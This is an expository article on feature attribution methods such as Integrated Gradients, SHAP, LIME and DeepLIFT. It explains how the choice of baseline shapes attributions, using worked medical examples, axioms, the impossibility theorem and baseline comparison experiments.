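# Testing feature attribution methods and choosing their baselines on real data

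## What feature attributions are and why they need a baseline

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each feature contributed to it. The features are the model's inputs, such as the pixels of an X-ray, the letters of a DNA sequence or the values of a blood test, and the prediction is an output such as the probability of a disease. A feature's score is positive if it raised the output, negative if it lowered it, and near zero if it made little difference. For images, people usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the picture. Developers use attributions to find faults in a model, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis.

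A feature can raise or lower a model's output only relative to some reference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution for an input relative to a baseline, which is a reference input that represents the absence of the features. The paper starts from how people assign blame. Someone who says that a loose wire caused a fire is comparing the house with the same house without the loose wire. Most models need a number for every feature, so someone has to choose the number that represents a feature's absence.

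### One patient and two baselines

A model with two features is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a clinic computes a risk score from blood glucose, in millimoles per litre, and age, in years:

risk = 0.5 × glucose + 0.02 × age

A patient with glucose 5 and age 70 gets a score of 2.5 + 1.4 = 3.9. The obvious attribution gives each feature its own term, which makes glucose the main reason for the score. This attribution uses a person with glucose 0 and age 0 as its baseline. If the baseline is instead an average patient of the clinic, who has glucose 5.5 and age 50 and scores 3.75, only a difference of 0.15 is left to explain. Glucose then gets 0.5 × (5 − 5.5) = −0.25, and age gets 0.02 × (70 − 50) = 0.4.

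| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Glucose | Age | Sum of attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose 0, age 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Average patient (glucose 5.5, age 50) | 3.75 | −0.25 | 0.4 | 0.15 |

Changing the baseline changed the top feature and the sign of glucose's attribution, although the model and the patient stayed the same. Both sets of attributions are correct. With the zero baseline, they divide up the whole score, and with the average patient as the baseline, they divide up the difference between this patient's score and the average patient's. A doctor who wants to know why this patient scores above average needs the second baseline. She would be wrong to conclude from glucose's −0.25 that glucose protects people, because more glucose always raises this score and this patient has slightly less of it than average. It is hard to think of a medical question that the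 zero baseline fits, since nobody lives with a blood glucose of zero.

### How the main methods work

Saliency maps use no baseline. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of an image classifier's score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score changes as the pixel changes, and plotted its size. One backward pass through the network gives the whole map. For the risk model, the gradients are 0.5 for glucose and 0.02 for age for every patient, so they describe the formula rather than any particular patient. They also depend on the units. If glucose were measured in milligrams per decilitre, its gradient would shrink to about 0.028, only slightly more than the gradient for age.

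Gradients have a worse problem, saturation, which occurs wherever a network's output has levelled off. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate it with a tiny network that adds two inputs and caps the sum at 1. If both inputs are 1, a small change in either doesn't change the output, so both gradients are zero, even though the inputs are the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

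Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the value of the feature. On the risk model this gives 2.5 and 1.4, the same attributions as a baseline of zero. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the method uses a reference of all zeros, even though the user never chose one. The method still fails under saturation, because the gradient is zero there and so the product is zero whatever the feature's value.

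Occlusion tests how much part of an input matters by covering it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered portions of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed; a large drop marks an important region. Biologists do much the same with DNA sequences when they change one letter at a time on a computer. Whatever covers the patch serves as the baseline. Occlusion requires a separate run of the model for every patch, and it fails on the capped sum too: covering either input alone leaves the output at 1, so each input appears unimportant.

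Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT avoids this problem by measuring finite differences. It runs the network on a reference input, which the user chooses, and on the actual input, and records how much each neuron's activation changes between the two. A single backward pass then divides the change in the output among the changes in the inputs, layer by layer. The simplest DeepLIFT rule replaces the gradient, which is the slope at one point, with the neuron's total change in output divided by its total change in input. For the capped sum with a zero reference, each input gets one half. To choose the reference, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

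SHAP borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value shares out a payoff among players who earned it together. Start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time in some order, and record how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write it as

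φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected output of the model when it has only the features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. In practice, software often estimates v(S) by filling the absent features with values from other records in the data, so the data set becomes the baseline. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP reduces to the weight times the difference between the feature and its mean: −0.25 and 0.4 for the patient above. With M features there are 2 to the power M sets, and exact calculation soon becomes hopeless for most models, which is why SHAP is really a family of approximations.

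LIME fits a simple model to a complicated one. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) remove random parts of the input (words in a text, or patches of similar pixels, which they paint grey), run the classifier on each altered copy, and fit a linear model with few terms to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. LIME also uses a baseline, which is grey for image patches and absence for words. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

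*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) gives up detail to produce a map that differs clearly between classes. It uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, whose feature maps respond to larger patterns while keeping their rough position. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map, adds up the maps weighted by these averages, and sets negative values to zero. It needs no baseline, and its scores do not add up to any particular quantity. In the networks used in the paper, the map has 14 by 14 cells before it is enlarged to the size of the image, so a small lesion may occupy only part of one cell.

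Integrated Gradients (IG) adds up gradients on the straight line from a baseline to the input, and Expected Gradients (EG) repeats this over many baselines and averages the results. Occlusion, DeepLIFT, SHAP and IG all agree on a linear model if they share a baseline, but they can disagree on other models. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. IG assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, while Shapley values assign half to each number. Occlusion would assign 1 to each, which adds up to 2. They call the choice between IG and Shapley values "somewhat subjective". That seems right, because x₁ alone determines the output near this input, but raising either number from zero by itself would leave the output at zero.

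### The formula for Integrated Gradients

IG deserves a closer look because so much of the work on baselines uses it. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here f is the model, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α marks a position on the line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). The term ∂f/∂xᵢ is the gradient for feature i at that position, and the integral averages it over the line. IG multiplies this average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the feature's change from baseline to input. In the capped sum, both inputs rise from 0 to 1 together, and their sum reaches the cap halfway. The gradient for each input is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so each gets an attribution of one half, the same as from DeepLIFT.

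The attributions always sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. The proof is short. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the model's output at position α. As α grows, each feature moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the chain rule gives

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

with the gradients taken at that same position. Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). The right side becomes the sum of the IG attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, note that the same argument works for curved paths. The total depends only on the two endpoints, while each feature's part of it depends on the route.

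Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually come within 5% of the exact value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check that the attributions add up and to use more points if they do not. This check catches numerical error but not a badly chosen baseline, since completeness holds for every baseline. They also recommend a baseline at which the model's output is near zero, so that the attributions divide up the prediction itself. The zero patient in the glucose example meets this condition perfectly, which suggests that the condition guarantees little on its own. Their other condition, that the baseline should carry no signal at all, matters more but is much harder to verify.

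Under the IG formula, a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets zero attribution, however the model uses it, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, imagine a model that has correctly learned that low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient whose blood sugar is 0. With an all-zeros baseline, blood sugar gets no attribution, although a level of 0 would be fatal. Similarly, with a black baseline, IG gives no attribution to the black parts of a killer whale in an image. Sturmfels and colleagues accept that this follows from the meaning of a baseline, because a feature that counts as absent should get no attribution. It becomes a problem when the value chosen for "absent" also means something in the data.

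The baseline's effect is stranger when features interact. Sarpong and Commey multiply two features, f = x₁ × x₂, and explain the output of 1 at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets an attribution of one half. With (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, even though setting the first to zero would make the product 0.

EG softens the problem by not relying on any single reference. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define it as

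EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ]

where E is the average over baselines x′ drawn at random from the data and over positions α drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The attributions then sum to the model's output minus its average output over the baselines. A black pixel now gets compared with many pixels that are not black. The blind spot does not disappear altogether, though. In the linear risk model, EG gives glucose 0.5 times its distance from the average, so a patient with exactly average glucose gets zero: the comparisons with higher and lower patients cancel. Anyone who uses EG still has to decide whose records go into the pool. Kinds of baseline range from black images to shuffled DNA, and experiments that vary nothing else show how much they matter.

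### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Suppose two hospitals supply the X-rays for training a pneumonia classifier. One treats far more pneumonia, and its machine prints a small mark in the corner of every film. The mark predicts the label, so training can easily produce a classifier whose output depends mainly on the mark. A good attribution method would then highlight the corner, but a radiologist would call the heatmap wrong because there is no pneumonia there.

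The radiologist is right about the disease, but the heatmap correctly shows what the model uses. Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model uses. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what experts or biology consider relevant. A heatmap that highlighted the lungs would look far more plausible to the radiologist, but it would hide what she most needs to know, which is that the model relies on something else.

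Ribeiro and colleagues had a real example of this with text. Their classifier separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Given those counts, the explanation was very likely faithful, and it was useful because it was implausible.

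When attributions agree with experts, that is evidence that they are plausible, but not necessarily that they are faithful to what the network used. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, marked the lesions that a person can see, and confirmed that the attributions pointed to them. This would be evidence of faithfulness only if the network relied on the lesions, which is unknown, and a method that responded only to high-contrast spots might also pass. If a heatmap misses the lesion, the network may have ignored the lesion, or the attribution method may have failed. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that every empirical test they could think of could not separate these two faults from each other or from artefacts of altering the data, and they gave this as their reason for designing IG from mathematical requirements.

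### Ground truth and chance level

A test needs a correct answer, or "ground truth", to score against. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. Ground truth about the data is what produced the labels, such as the lesion that made a scan positive or the stretch of DNA where a protein binds. Ground truth about the model is the set of features that actually influence its prediction, including spurious ones such as the hospital's mark. Real data sets often come with some ground truth about the data, because experts can outline a tumour and laboratories can map binding sites, but an outline of a tumour does not establish that the network used it.

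Ground truth about which features a model uses is rare on real data. The direct test is to remove a feature and see how the output changes, but something has to replace that feature. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues warn that the replacement may introduce artefacts or produce an input unlike anything in the training data. The model's output on such an input may mean little. They therefore build artificial data whose parts can be added or removed without these problems. Knowing the network's weights does not solve the problem either. In the glucose example, every weight is known and the correct attribution still depends on the baseline, so any ground truth for attributions has to specify a baseline.

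Scores also need to be compared with the chance level of the test, which is the score that an attribution carrying no information would get. In the pointing game, which Selvaraju and colleagues describe, a heatmap scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the object that a person has outlined. A hit rate of 55% is close to worthless if the outline fills half of the picture, because a point placed at random would hit half of the time, but it is impressive if the outline fills only 2%.

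The chance level can vary widely within one benchmark. Erion and colleagues compared attribution methods, including a random attribution, on synthetic data with 18 measures, all of which keep or remove features according to their attributions. On the 12 measures that treat positive and negative attributions separately, the random attribution scored between −0.11 and 0.11, while EG scored between 3.5 and 4.0. On the six that use only the size of the attributions, random scores ranged from about 0.28 to 0.72. Plain gradients scored 0.887 on one of those six, which is less impressive given that the random attribution scored 0.715 and IG 0.920. Uniform noise may also be too easy to beat on medical images. If lesions tend to lie near the middle of the frame, an attribution that highlights the middle of every image would score higher than noise without using the model at all.

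Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 measures for testing attributions. Deletion and insertion tests remove or restore features in order of attribution and track the model's output. Other researchers generate data with a known rule, add an artificial feature to real images, or deliberately alter a model, so that they know at least part of what the model uses. Comparisons with radiologists' outlines or known binding sites score attributions against the data, which is informative about the model only to the extent that it has learned the same thing. User studies measure whether people who see an attribution judge the prediction any better, without comparing the attribution to a correct answer.

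## What mathematical results say attributions can and cannot show

Integrated Gradients (IG) is based on mathematical requirements called axioms. A proof can show whether a method satisfies an axiom for every model, without any data. Axioms would be most useful if only one method satisfied them all. They nearly narrow the choice to one method, but only after someone has chosen the baseline.

### What the axioms determine

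Most of the literature starts from four axioms:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. Game theorists call this efficiency.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the model's output gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

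In Shapley's original setting, where players are either present or absent, exactly one method satisfies these axioms. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves this by first considering a game whose value is 1 if every member of a given group takes part and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group never change the value, so they get nothing. The members are interchangeable, so they share the 1 equally. Every other game is a weighted sum of games like this, so linearity determines each player's share.

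A patient always has some glucose level, so Shapley's result applies to a model only after someone has chosen what to substitute for an absent feature. The uniqueness theorem for SHAP in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) assumes a function that turns each combination of present and absent features into an actual input, and a different function yields a different unique answer. Sundararajan and Najmi had already complained in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019) that methods bearing Shapley's name give very different results, which they thought made the uniqueness claim meaningless.

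Sundararajan and Najmi also found a gap in the original argument for SHAP. Lundberg and Lee had claimed that their axioms made symmetry unnecessary. The counterexample is a model that multiplies three features, all equal to 1, and a method that introduces the features in one fixed order. The product stays at zero until the third feature is introduced, so that feature gets all the credit. This method satisfies Lundberg and Lee's axioms, yet Shapley values give each feature a third of the credit. The 2025 proof includes a form of symmetry as a condition.

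When features are continuous, more than one method satisfies the four axioms even if the baseline is fixed. With two features, the baseline and the input can be drawn as opposite corners of a rectangle. IG follows the diagonal between them, while Shapley values average the two routes along the edges, each of which changes one feature completely and then the other. Infinitely many other routes and averages of routes also satisfy the axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi show that Shapley values approach IG if each feature's change is cut into many tiny steps and each step counts as a separate player.

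Further axioms separate IG from Shapley values with a fixed baseline. Both methods are scale-invariant, so switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes no attribution. Under some technical conditions, IG is the only scale-invariant method that also satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and proportionality. Proportionality requires that if a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, attributions are proportional to the features' values. Replacing proportionality with demand monotonicity leaves Shapley values with a fixed baseline as the only method. Under demand monotonicity, if a model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature's value never lowers its attribution. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, with a zero baseline, the attributions sum to 216. IG gives 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1, and Shapley values give 170 and 46.

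Few users will have a firm view on which of those is right, and for many purposes it won't matter. The baseline usually matters more, but none of these axioms helps to choose it, since they all hold even when the baseline is the patient with a glucose of zero. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, try to avoid the choice by defining the baseline through the model's output. They move the input until the classifier gives every class nearly the same probability. The attributions then sum to the change in output between the original input and the point where the search stopped. That point is still a baseline, and equal probabilities are only one of several possible meanings of "no information".

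### Three meanings of an absent feature

Shapley values depend on v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are known. There are three common ways to define v(S). The fixed-baseline version gives the absent features the baseline's values. The marginal version draws them from the data, regardless of the known features' values, and averages the output. The conditional version does the same but draws only from cases that match the known features. Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional definitions agree only if the features are independent.

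A small example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a hospital's records store body temperature twice, as the difference from the average, so x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and both have mean zero. The model is f = x₁ and does not use x₂. A patient has x₁ = x₂ = 2.

| Known features | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 2 |
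| Both | 2 | 2 |
| **Shapley values of x₁ and x₂** | **2 and 0** | **1 and 1** |

In the conditional version, x₂ determines x₁, so the expected output rises to 2 as soon as either feature is added. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so it gets half the credit. A fixed baseline of zero gives the same result as the marginal version.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use nearly the same example and conclude that the conditional version is wrong. They treat the model as a system whose inputs cause its output, so finding an input's effect means setting its value and letting the others vary as they usually do. Setting x₂ does not change x₁, even if the two always match in real patients, because the intervention changes the model's input and not the patient. They therefore conclude that the marginal average is the right one.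 Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was correct, and they wrote the paper partly to stop others from trying to improve it.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem on real data. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features, and seven of the features got a weight of exactly zero. Conditional Shapley values, computed from the training records, still gave those seven non-zero attributions. The estimates were also fragile, since adding a tiny amount of noise to the data was enough to give every feature an equal share of the credit. After the noise is added, no two patients share an exact value, so the only record that matches a patient's values is the patient's own. Whichever feature comes first in an ordering then gets all the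 credit, and averaging over the orderings makes the shares equal. Near matches can be counted as matches, but the attributions then depend on how close a match has to be.

The marginal version has its own weakness, because it runs the model on impossible inputs. In the temperature example, it combines one patient's x₁ with another's x₂. A second model, f = 3x₁ − 2x₂, gives the same output as f = x₁ for every real patient, since x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Its marginal attributions for our patient are 6 and −4. They describe the formula correctly, but they depend on how it behaves when the two temperatures differ, which never happens. For a neural network, the training data don't constrain that behaviour. The conditional attributions are 1 and 1 for both models.

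Arguments of this kind have kept the conditional version in use. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reviews the argument that marginal values can mislead when features are highly correlated. It proposes another version that also counts the effects a feature has through other features, which requires at least partial knowledge of what causes what. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard but notes that the conditional distribution is usually unknown and has to be approximated. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes the choice between marginal and conditional values as a tension between being "true to the model" and "true to the data", terms from earlier work by Chen and colleagues.

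The dispute between marginal and conditional attributions is mostly about which question the user has. Someone who needs to know whether a model uses a patient's ethnicity should use the marginal version, because the conditional version may give ethnicity a large score even when the model never receives it. Someone who worries that postcode stands in for ethnicity is also asking about the data, and a marginal attribution of zero for ethnicity would falsely reassure them. Janzing and colleagues seem right to me to prefer the marginal version for faithfulness in the narrow sense, since it describes the function the model computes, but that description includes the model's behaviour on inputs that no patient has.

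### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose a laboratory machine measures a blood marker with an error that varies from day to day. Its reading is x₁ = y + n, where y is the disease signal and n is that day's error. The laboratory also runs a blank sample each day, which gives the error alone, x₂ = n. If y and n are independent, x₂ by itself carries no information about the disease. But the model f = x₁ − x₂ predicts y exactly, and it needs x₂ to remove the error. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable.

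Take a patient with y = 2 on a day with n = 1, so that x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and let y and n both have mean zero. With a baseline of zero, IG gives 3 to x₁ and −1 to x₂, and marginal Shapley values are the same. Haufe and colleagues raised this problem for models of brain recordings, and Wilming and colleagues raised it as a criticism of attribution methods in general. They consider it an error to give x₂ importance. People use attributions to find out what is related to a disease, and a researcher who sees a large score for x₂ may look for a biological explanation in a blank sample. In a brain scan, the equivalent mistake would be to assign a mental function to a region that only picks up noise.

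The reply is that the attribution is faithful because the model does subtract x₂. If x₂ had been 0 that day with the same x₁, the output would have been 3 instead of 2. The blank sample also improves the prediction. If y and n are normally distributed with equal variance, the best guess from x₁ alone is half of x₁, and its average squared error is half the variance of y. Adding x₂ reduces that error to zero. So x₂ is unrelated to the disease on its own but informative about it once x₁ is known.

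Conditional Shapley values also give the suppressor, x₂, a nonzero score. Under the same assumptions, the expected output is 0 with no features, 1.5 with x₁ alone, 0 with x₂ alone and 2 with both. The resulting scores are 1.75 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. The score for x₂ is smaller in magnitude than before and has the opposite sign.

Here the faithful answer differs from the answer about the disease, so no single score can give both. The reply seems stronger as a defence of the methods, since they claim to describe the model, while the criticism is stronger against the way people use them. The difference also means that a test whose ground truth is "features related to the label" will mark a faithful attribution as wrong whenever the model relies on a suppressor. A researcher who wants to know whether x₂ is related to the disease can check its correlation with y directly, without a model.

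### The impossibility theorem

The problems described so far arise when features depend on each other. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a result that applies even to a model with one feature. The proof covers methods that are complete and linear, including IG and the marginal form of SHAP, but not conditional SHAP.

Suppose a patient has a glucose of 7, the baseline is 5.5, and the doctor wants to know whether a slightly lower glucose would lower the risk score. Model A's score rises by 0.5 per unit of glucose at every level. Model B's score rises by 1 per unit up to 6.5 and falls by 0.5 per unit after that, perhaps because patients with higher readings in its training data received treatment. Both models score 0.75 higher at 7 than at 5.5. Since glucose is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal that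 difference, 0.75 for both models. But lowering glucose to 6.8 lowers model A's score by 0.1 and raises model B's by 0.1, so no rule based only on the attribution can give the doctor the right answer for both.

The theorem extends this to many features under two main conditions. First, the class of possible models must contain functions that bend in this way, as the class of neural networks easily does. Second, the baseline, or at least part of the pool of baselines, must lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, because otherwise the difference from the baseline would provide information about that neighbourhood. Expected Gradients is also complete and linear, so averaging over many baselines does not avoid this limitation.

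"No better than random guessing" refers here to the sensitivity and specificity of a rule that uses an attribution to predict whether the model's output rises with the feature near this input. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule is right about models whose output rises, and specificity is the probability that it is right about models whose output does not, each taken for the worst case in the class. Guessing "rises" at random with probability p gives sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any rule based on a complete and linear attribution has a specificity of at most 1 minus its sensitivity, so it can do no better than guessing. In the example, a rule that returns "rises" whenever the attribution is positive is always right about model A and always wrong about model B.

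The theorem applies to methods that satisfy its requirements, and it limits what a user can infer from their scores. Some later papers describe it incorrectly. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that it proves completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but IG has both. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

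The doctor can still answer her question directly by running the model at 6.8 and comparing the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of defining the task first and then evaluating the model repeatedly on relevant inputs. The user then knows which question the results answer. For very small changes, the plain gradient is enough, and at a glucose of 7 it is 0.5 for model A and −0.5 for model B. The gradient would be a poor guide to larger changes, because model B's score starts to fall again below 6.5. Repeated evaluation takes a lot of computation when the question involves many features at once, and a model could still behave differently between the points tested.

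### One model among many

The proofs above take the model as given, but retraining with a different random seed produces a different model. Caraker and colleagues study how this affects rankings of features by overall importance. They want a ranking to be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. (This sense of "complete" is unrelated to attributions adding up.) In the earlier example of the hospital that stores temperature twice, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on x₁, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies mainly on x₂. A faithful ranking has to put x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so it cannot be stable. Keeping the same ranking for both models means either being wrong about one of them or declaring a tie, which makes the ranking incomplete.

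This core argument is short and hard to dispute, but how often it matters has to be measured. In a preprint, Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 trained models, which gives interchangeable features nearly equal scores. They also checked their proofs by computer, which confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that a particular data set meets those assumptions.

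Attributions can change when a model is retrained with a different random seed. This isn't a fault in an attribution method meant to describe one model, since the model has changed. But it is a serious problem for a biologist who treats the top-ranked gene as a discovery, because when several genes' expression levels rise and fall together, the seed may have determined which one ranked first.

### Where proofs stop

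The impossibility theorem is about the worst case, and trained models may be far from it. For a linear model, a feature's attribution divided by the feature's distance from its baseline equals the model's slope for that feature, so the doctor can use the attribution to answer the question correctly. If a network is nearly linear between the baseline and the input, its attributions would be almost as reliable. Whether a particular network is that close to linear depends on its training and has to be measured.

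The dummy axiom has a similar limit. It guarantees zero attribution only for features that the model ignores completely, such as the seven with zero weights in the diabetes model. A trained neural network usually gives every input at least a small influence, so in practice an attribution method needs to rank weak influences below strong ones. The axiom doesn't guarantee that it will.

Software can also lose properties of the exact method. Deep SHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks, applies Shapley values one layer at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a network that multiplies three features, all equal to 1, with a baseline of zero. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first and then by x₃, Deep SHAP gives the three features scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, the scores become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, although the network computes the same function.

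Proofs about deletion tests on linear models and guarantees for counterfactual baselines hold only under conditions that someone has to check in each case. No theorem about an attribution method can establish that a network learned to recognise pneumonia rather than a mark in the corner of the X-ray, because that depends on the hospital's data and on what happened in training.

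## Experiments that change only the baseline

The axioms don't determine which baseline to use, and researchers have tried to choose one by experiment. They change only the baseline, keeping the model, input and attribution method fixed, and compare the attributions. The attributions often change a lot, but it is harder to decide which are better because the available tests use different criteria.

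### Zero, mean and median

Zeros are the most common baseline. Using them assumes that zero means "nothing there", which is plausible for a photograph, where zero is black, but wrong for blood glucose. The meaning of zero also depends on whether developers rescaled the data before training, as they often do. Standardisation, for example, subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so zero becomes the average.

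Suppose that, in the clinic from the earlier example, glucose has a standard deviation of 1.5 and age has a standard deviation of 15 years. The risk score, rewritten for standardised data, is 3.75 + 0.75 × glucose + 0.3 × age. It gives every patient the same score as before.

| Data the model receives | The patient's glucose and age | What a zero baseline means | Glucose attribution | Age attribution |
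|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 5 and 70 | Glucose 0, age 0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Standardised | −0.33 and 1.33 | Glucose 5.5, age 50 | −0.25 | 0.4 |

Two teams could truthfully report "a zero baseline" for this model and publish opposite signs for glucose.

Categorical features cause a further problem. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) point out that if software codes categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, zero is one of the categories. If blood groups were coded this way, a zero baseline would compare everyone with whichever group was coded 0. Haug and colleagues standardised the continuous features in their own data and coded the categories as integers, so a row of zeros combined average measurements with the category coded 0.

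Explicitly using the mean as the baseline at least makes the comparison clear. The mean works badly when no real case could have average values. For example, the mean of a yes-or-no feature is a fraction, and the mean of a thousand chest X-rays is a blurred image without sharp ribs. The median works better for skewed laboratory values, and for a yes-or-no feature it is the more common answer, but a record made up entirely of medians may still not resemble any actual patient.

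### Blur, noise and the most distant input

Blurring an image can seem a more natural way to remove information than painting it black. It assumes that the information the model uses is in the fine detail. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* warns that this favours edges and texture, since a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred. A large, smooth lesion could look almost the same in the blurred baseline and therefore get little attribution.

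A uniform noise baseline gives every pixel a random value, so no single colour is treated as absent. Any one draw will match some of the image's pixels by chance, and those pixels get almost no attribution, so users average over many draws. But image classifiers are not normally trained on noise, and their gradients near such images may mean little.

Gaussian noise centred on the input stays closer to real data, but on the clinic's risk score it would compare the patient with slightly altered copies of herself, some with higher glucose and some with lower. Over many draws the differences cancel and every feature's attribution shrinks to zero, as happens with any linear model. For other models, the remaining attributions reflect how sharply the output curves near the input, which users rarely want to know.

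The most distant baseline sets every pixel to whichever end of its range is farther away, so a pixel at 0.3 goes to 1 and a pixel at 0.7 goes to 0. Every pixel then differs from its baseline by at least half the range, which removes the blind spot for black or any other colour. But the result looks a bit like a photographic negative, and Sturmfels and colleagues object that it contains a lot of information about the original image. In a table of patients, the same rule produces a patient with an extreme value for every feature.

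### Training samples and healthy controls

Expected Gradients (EG) treats an absent feature as one that could have any value found in the data. It usually draws its baselines from the training set, but that set is rarely a natural comparison group. If a hospital collected four diseased scans for every healthy one, EG compares each patient with a mostly diseased group.

Healthy controls fix this if they resemble the patients in other ways. Suppose the clinic's healthy volunteers have an average glucose of 4.9 and an average age of 35. For our patient, glucose gets an attribution of 0.5 × (5 − 4.9) = 0.05 and age gets 0.02 × (70 − 35) = 0.7. Glucose has changed sign again, and much of the attribution for age comes from the volunteers being young. Medical researchers often match controls to patients by age and sex, and doing the same makes sense here.

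Matching on age and sex isn't enough for images. Another person's ribs are in slightly different places, so the straight line from that person's X-ray to the patient's runs through images that look like double exposures. Expected Gradients (EG) also needs more computation than Integrated Gradients (IG). Sturmfels and colleagues found that, with the same number of samples, EG's attributions added up to a value further from their required total than IG's did.

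### Comparisons on photographs and tables

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on Inception V4, an image classifier from the 2010s. They ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified photographs by attribution, replaced the top-ranked pixels, and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. Training samples and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, which suggests the result depends partly on how the test replaces pixels.

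A second version of the test replaced a box around the centre of the attributions. All the baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better than random noise. Objects in photographs tend to be in the middle, so the centre of even a random map is roughly where the object is. Sturmfels and colleagues did not recommend a best baseline.

They also showed why people can't choose one by eye. They altered a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner identified the digit, then trained a network that classified more than 99% correctly. Removing the corner patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it, and EG highlighted the corner. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced a neat outline of the digit that looked much more convincing.

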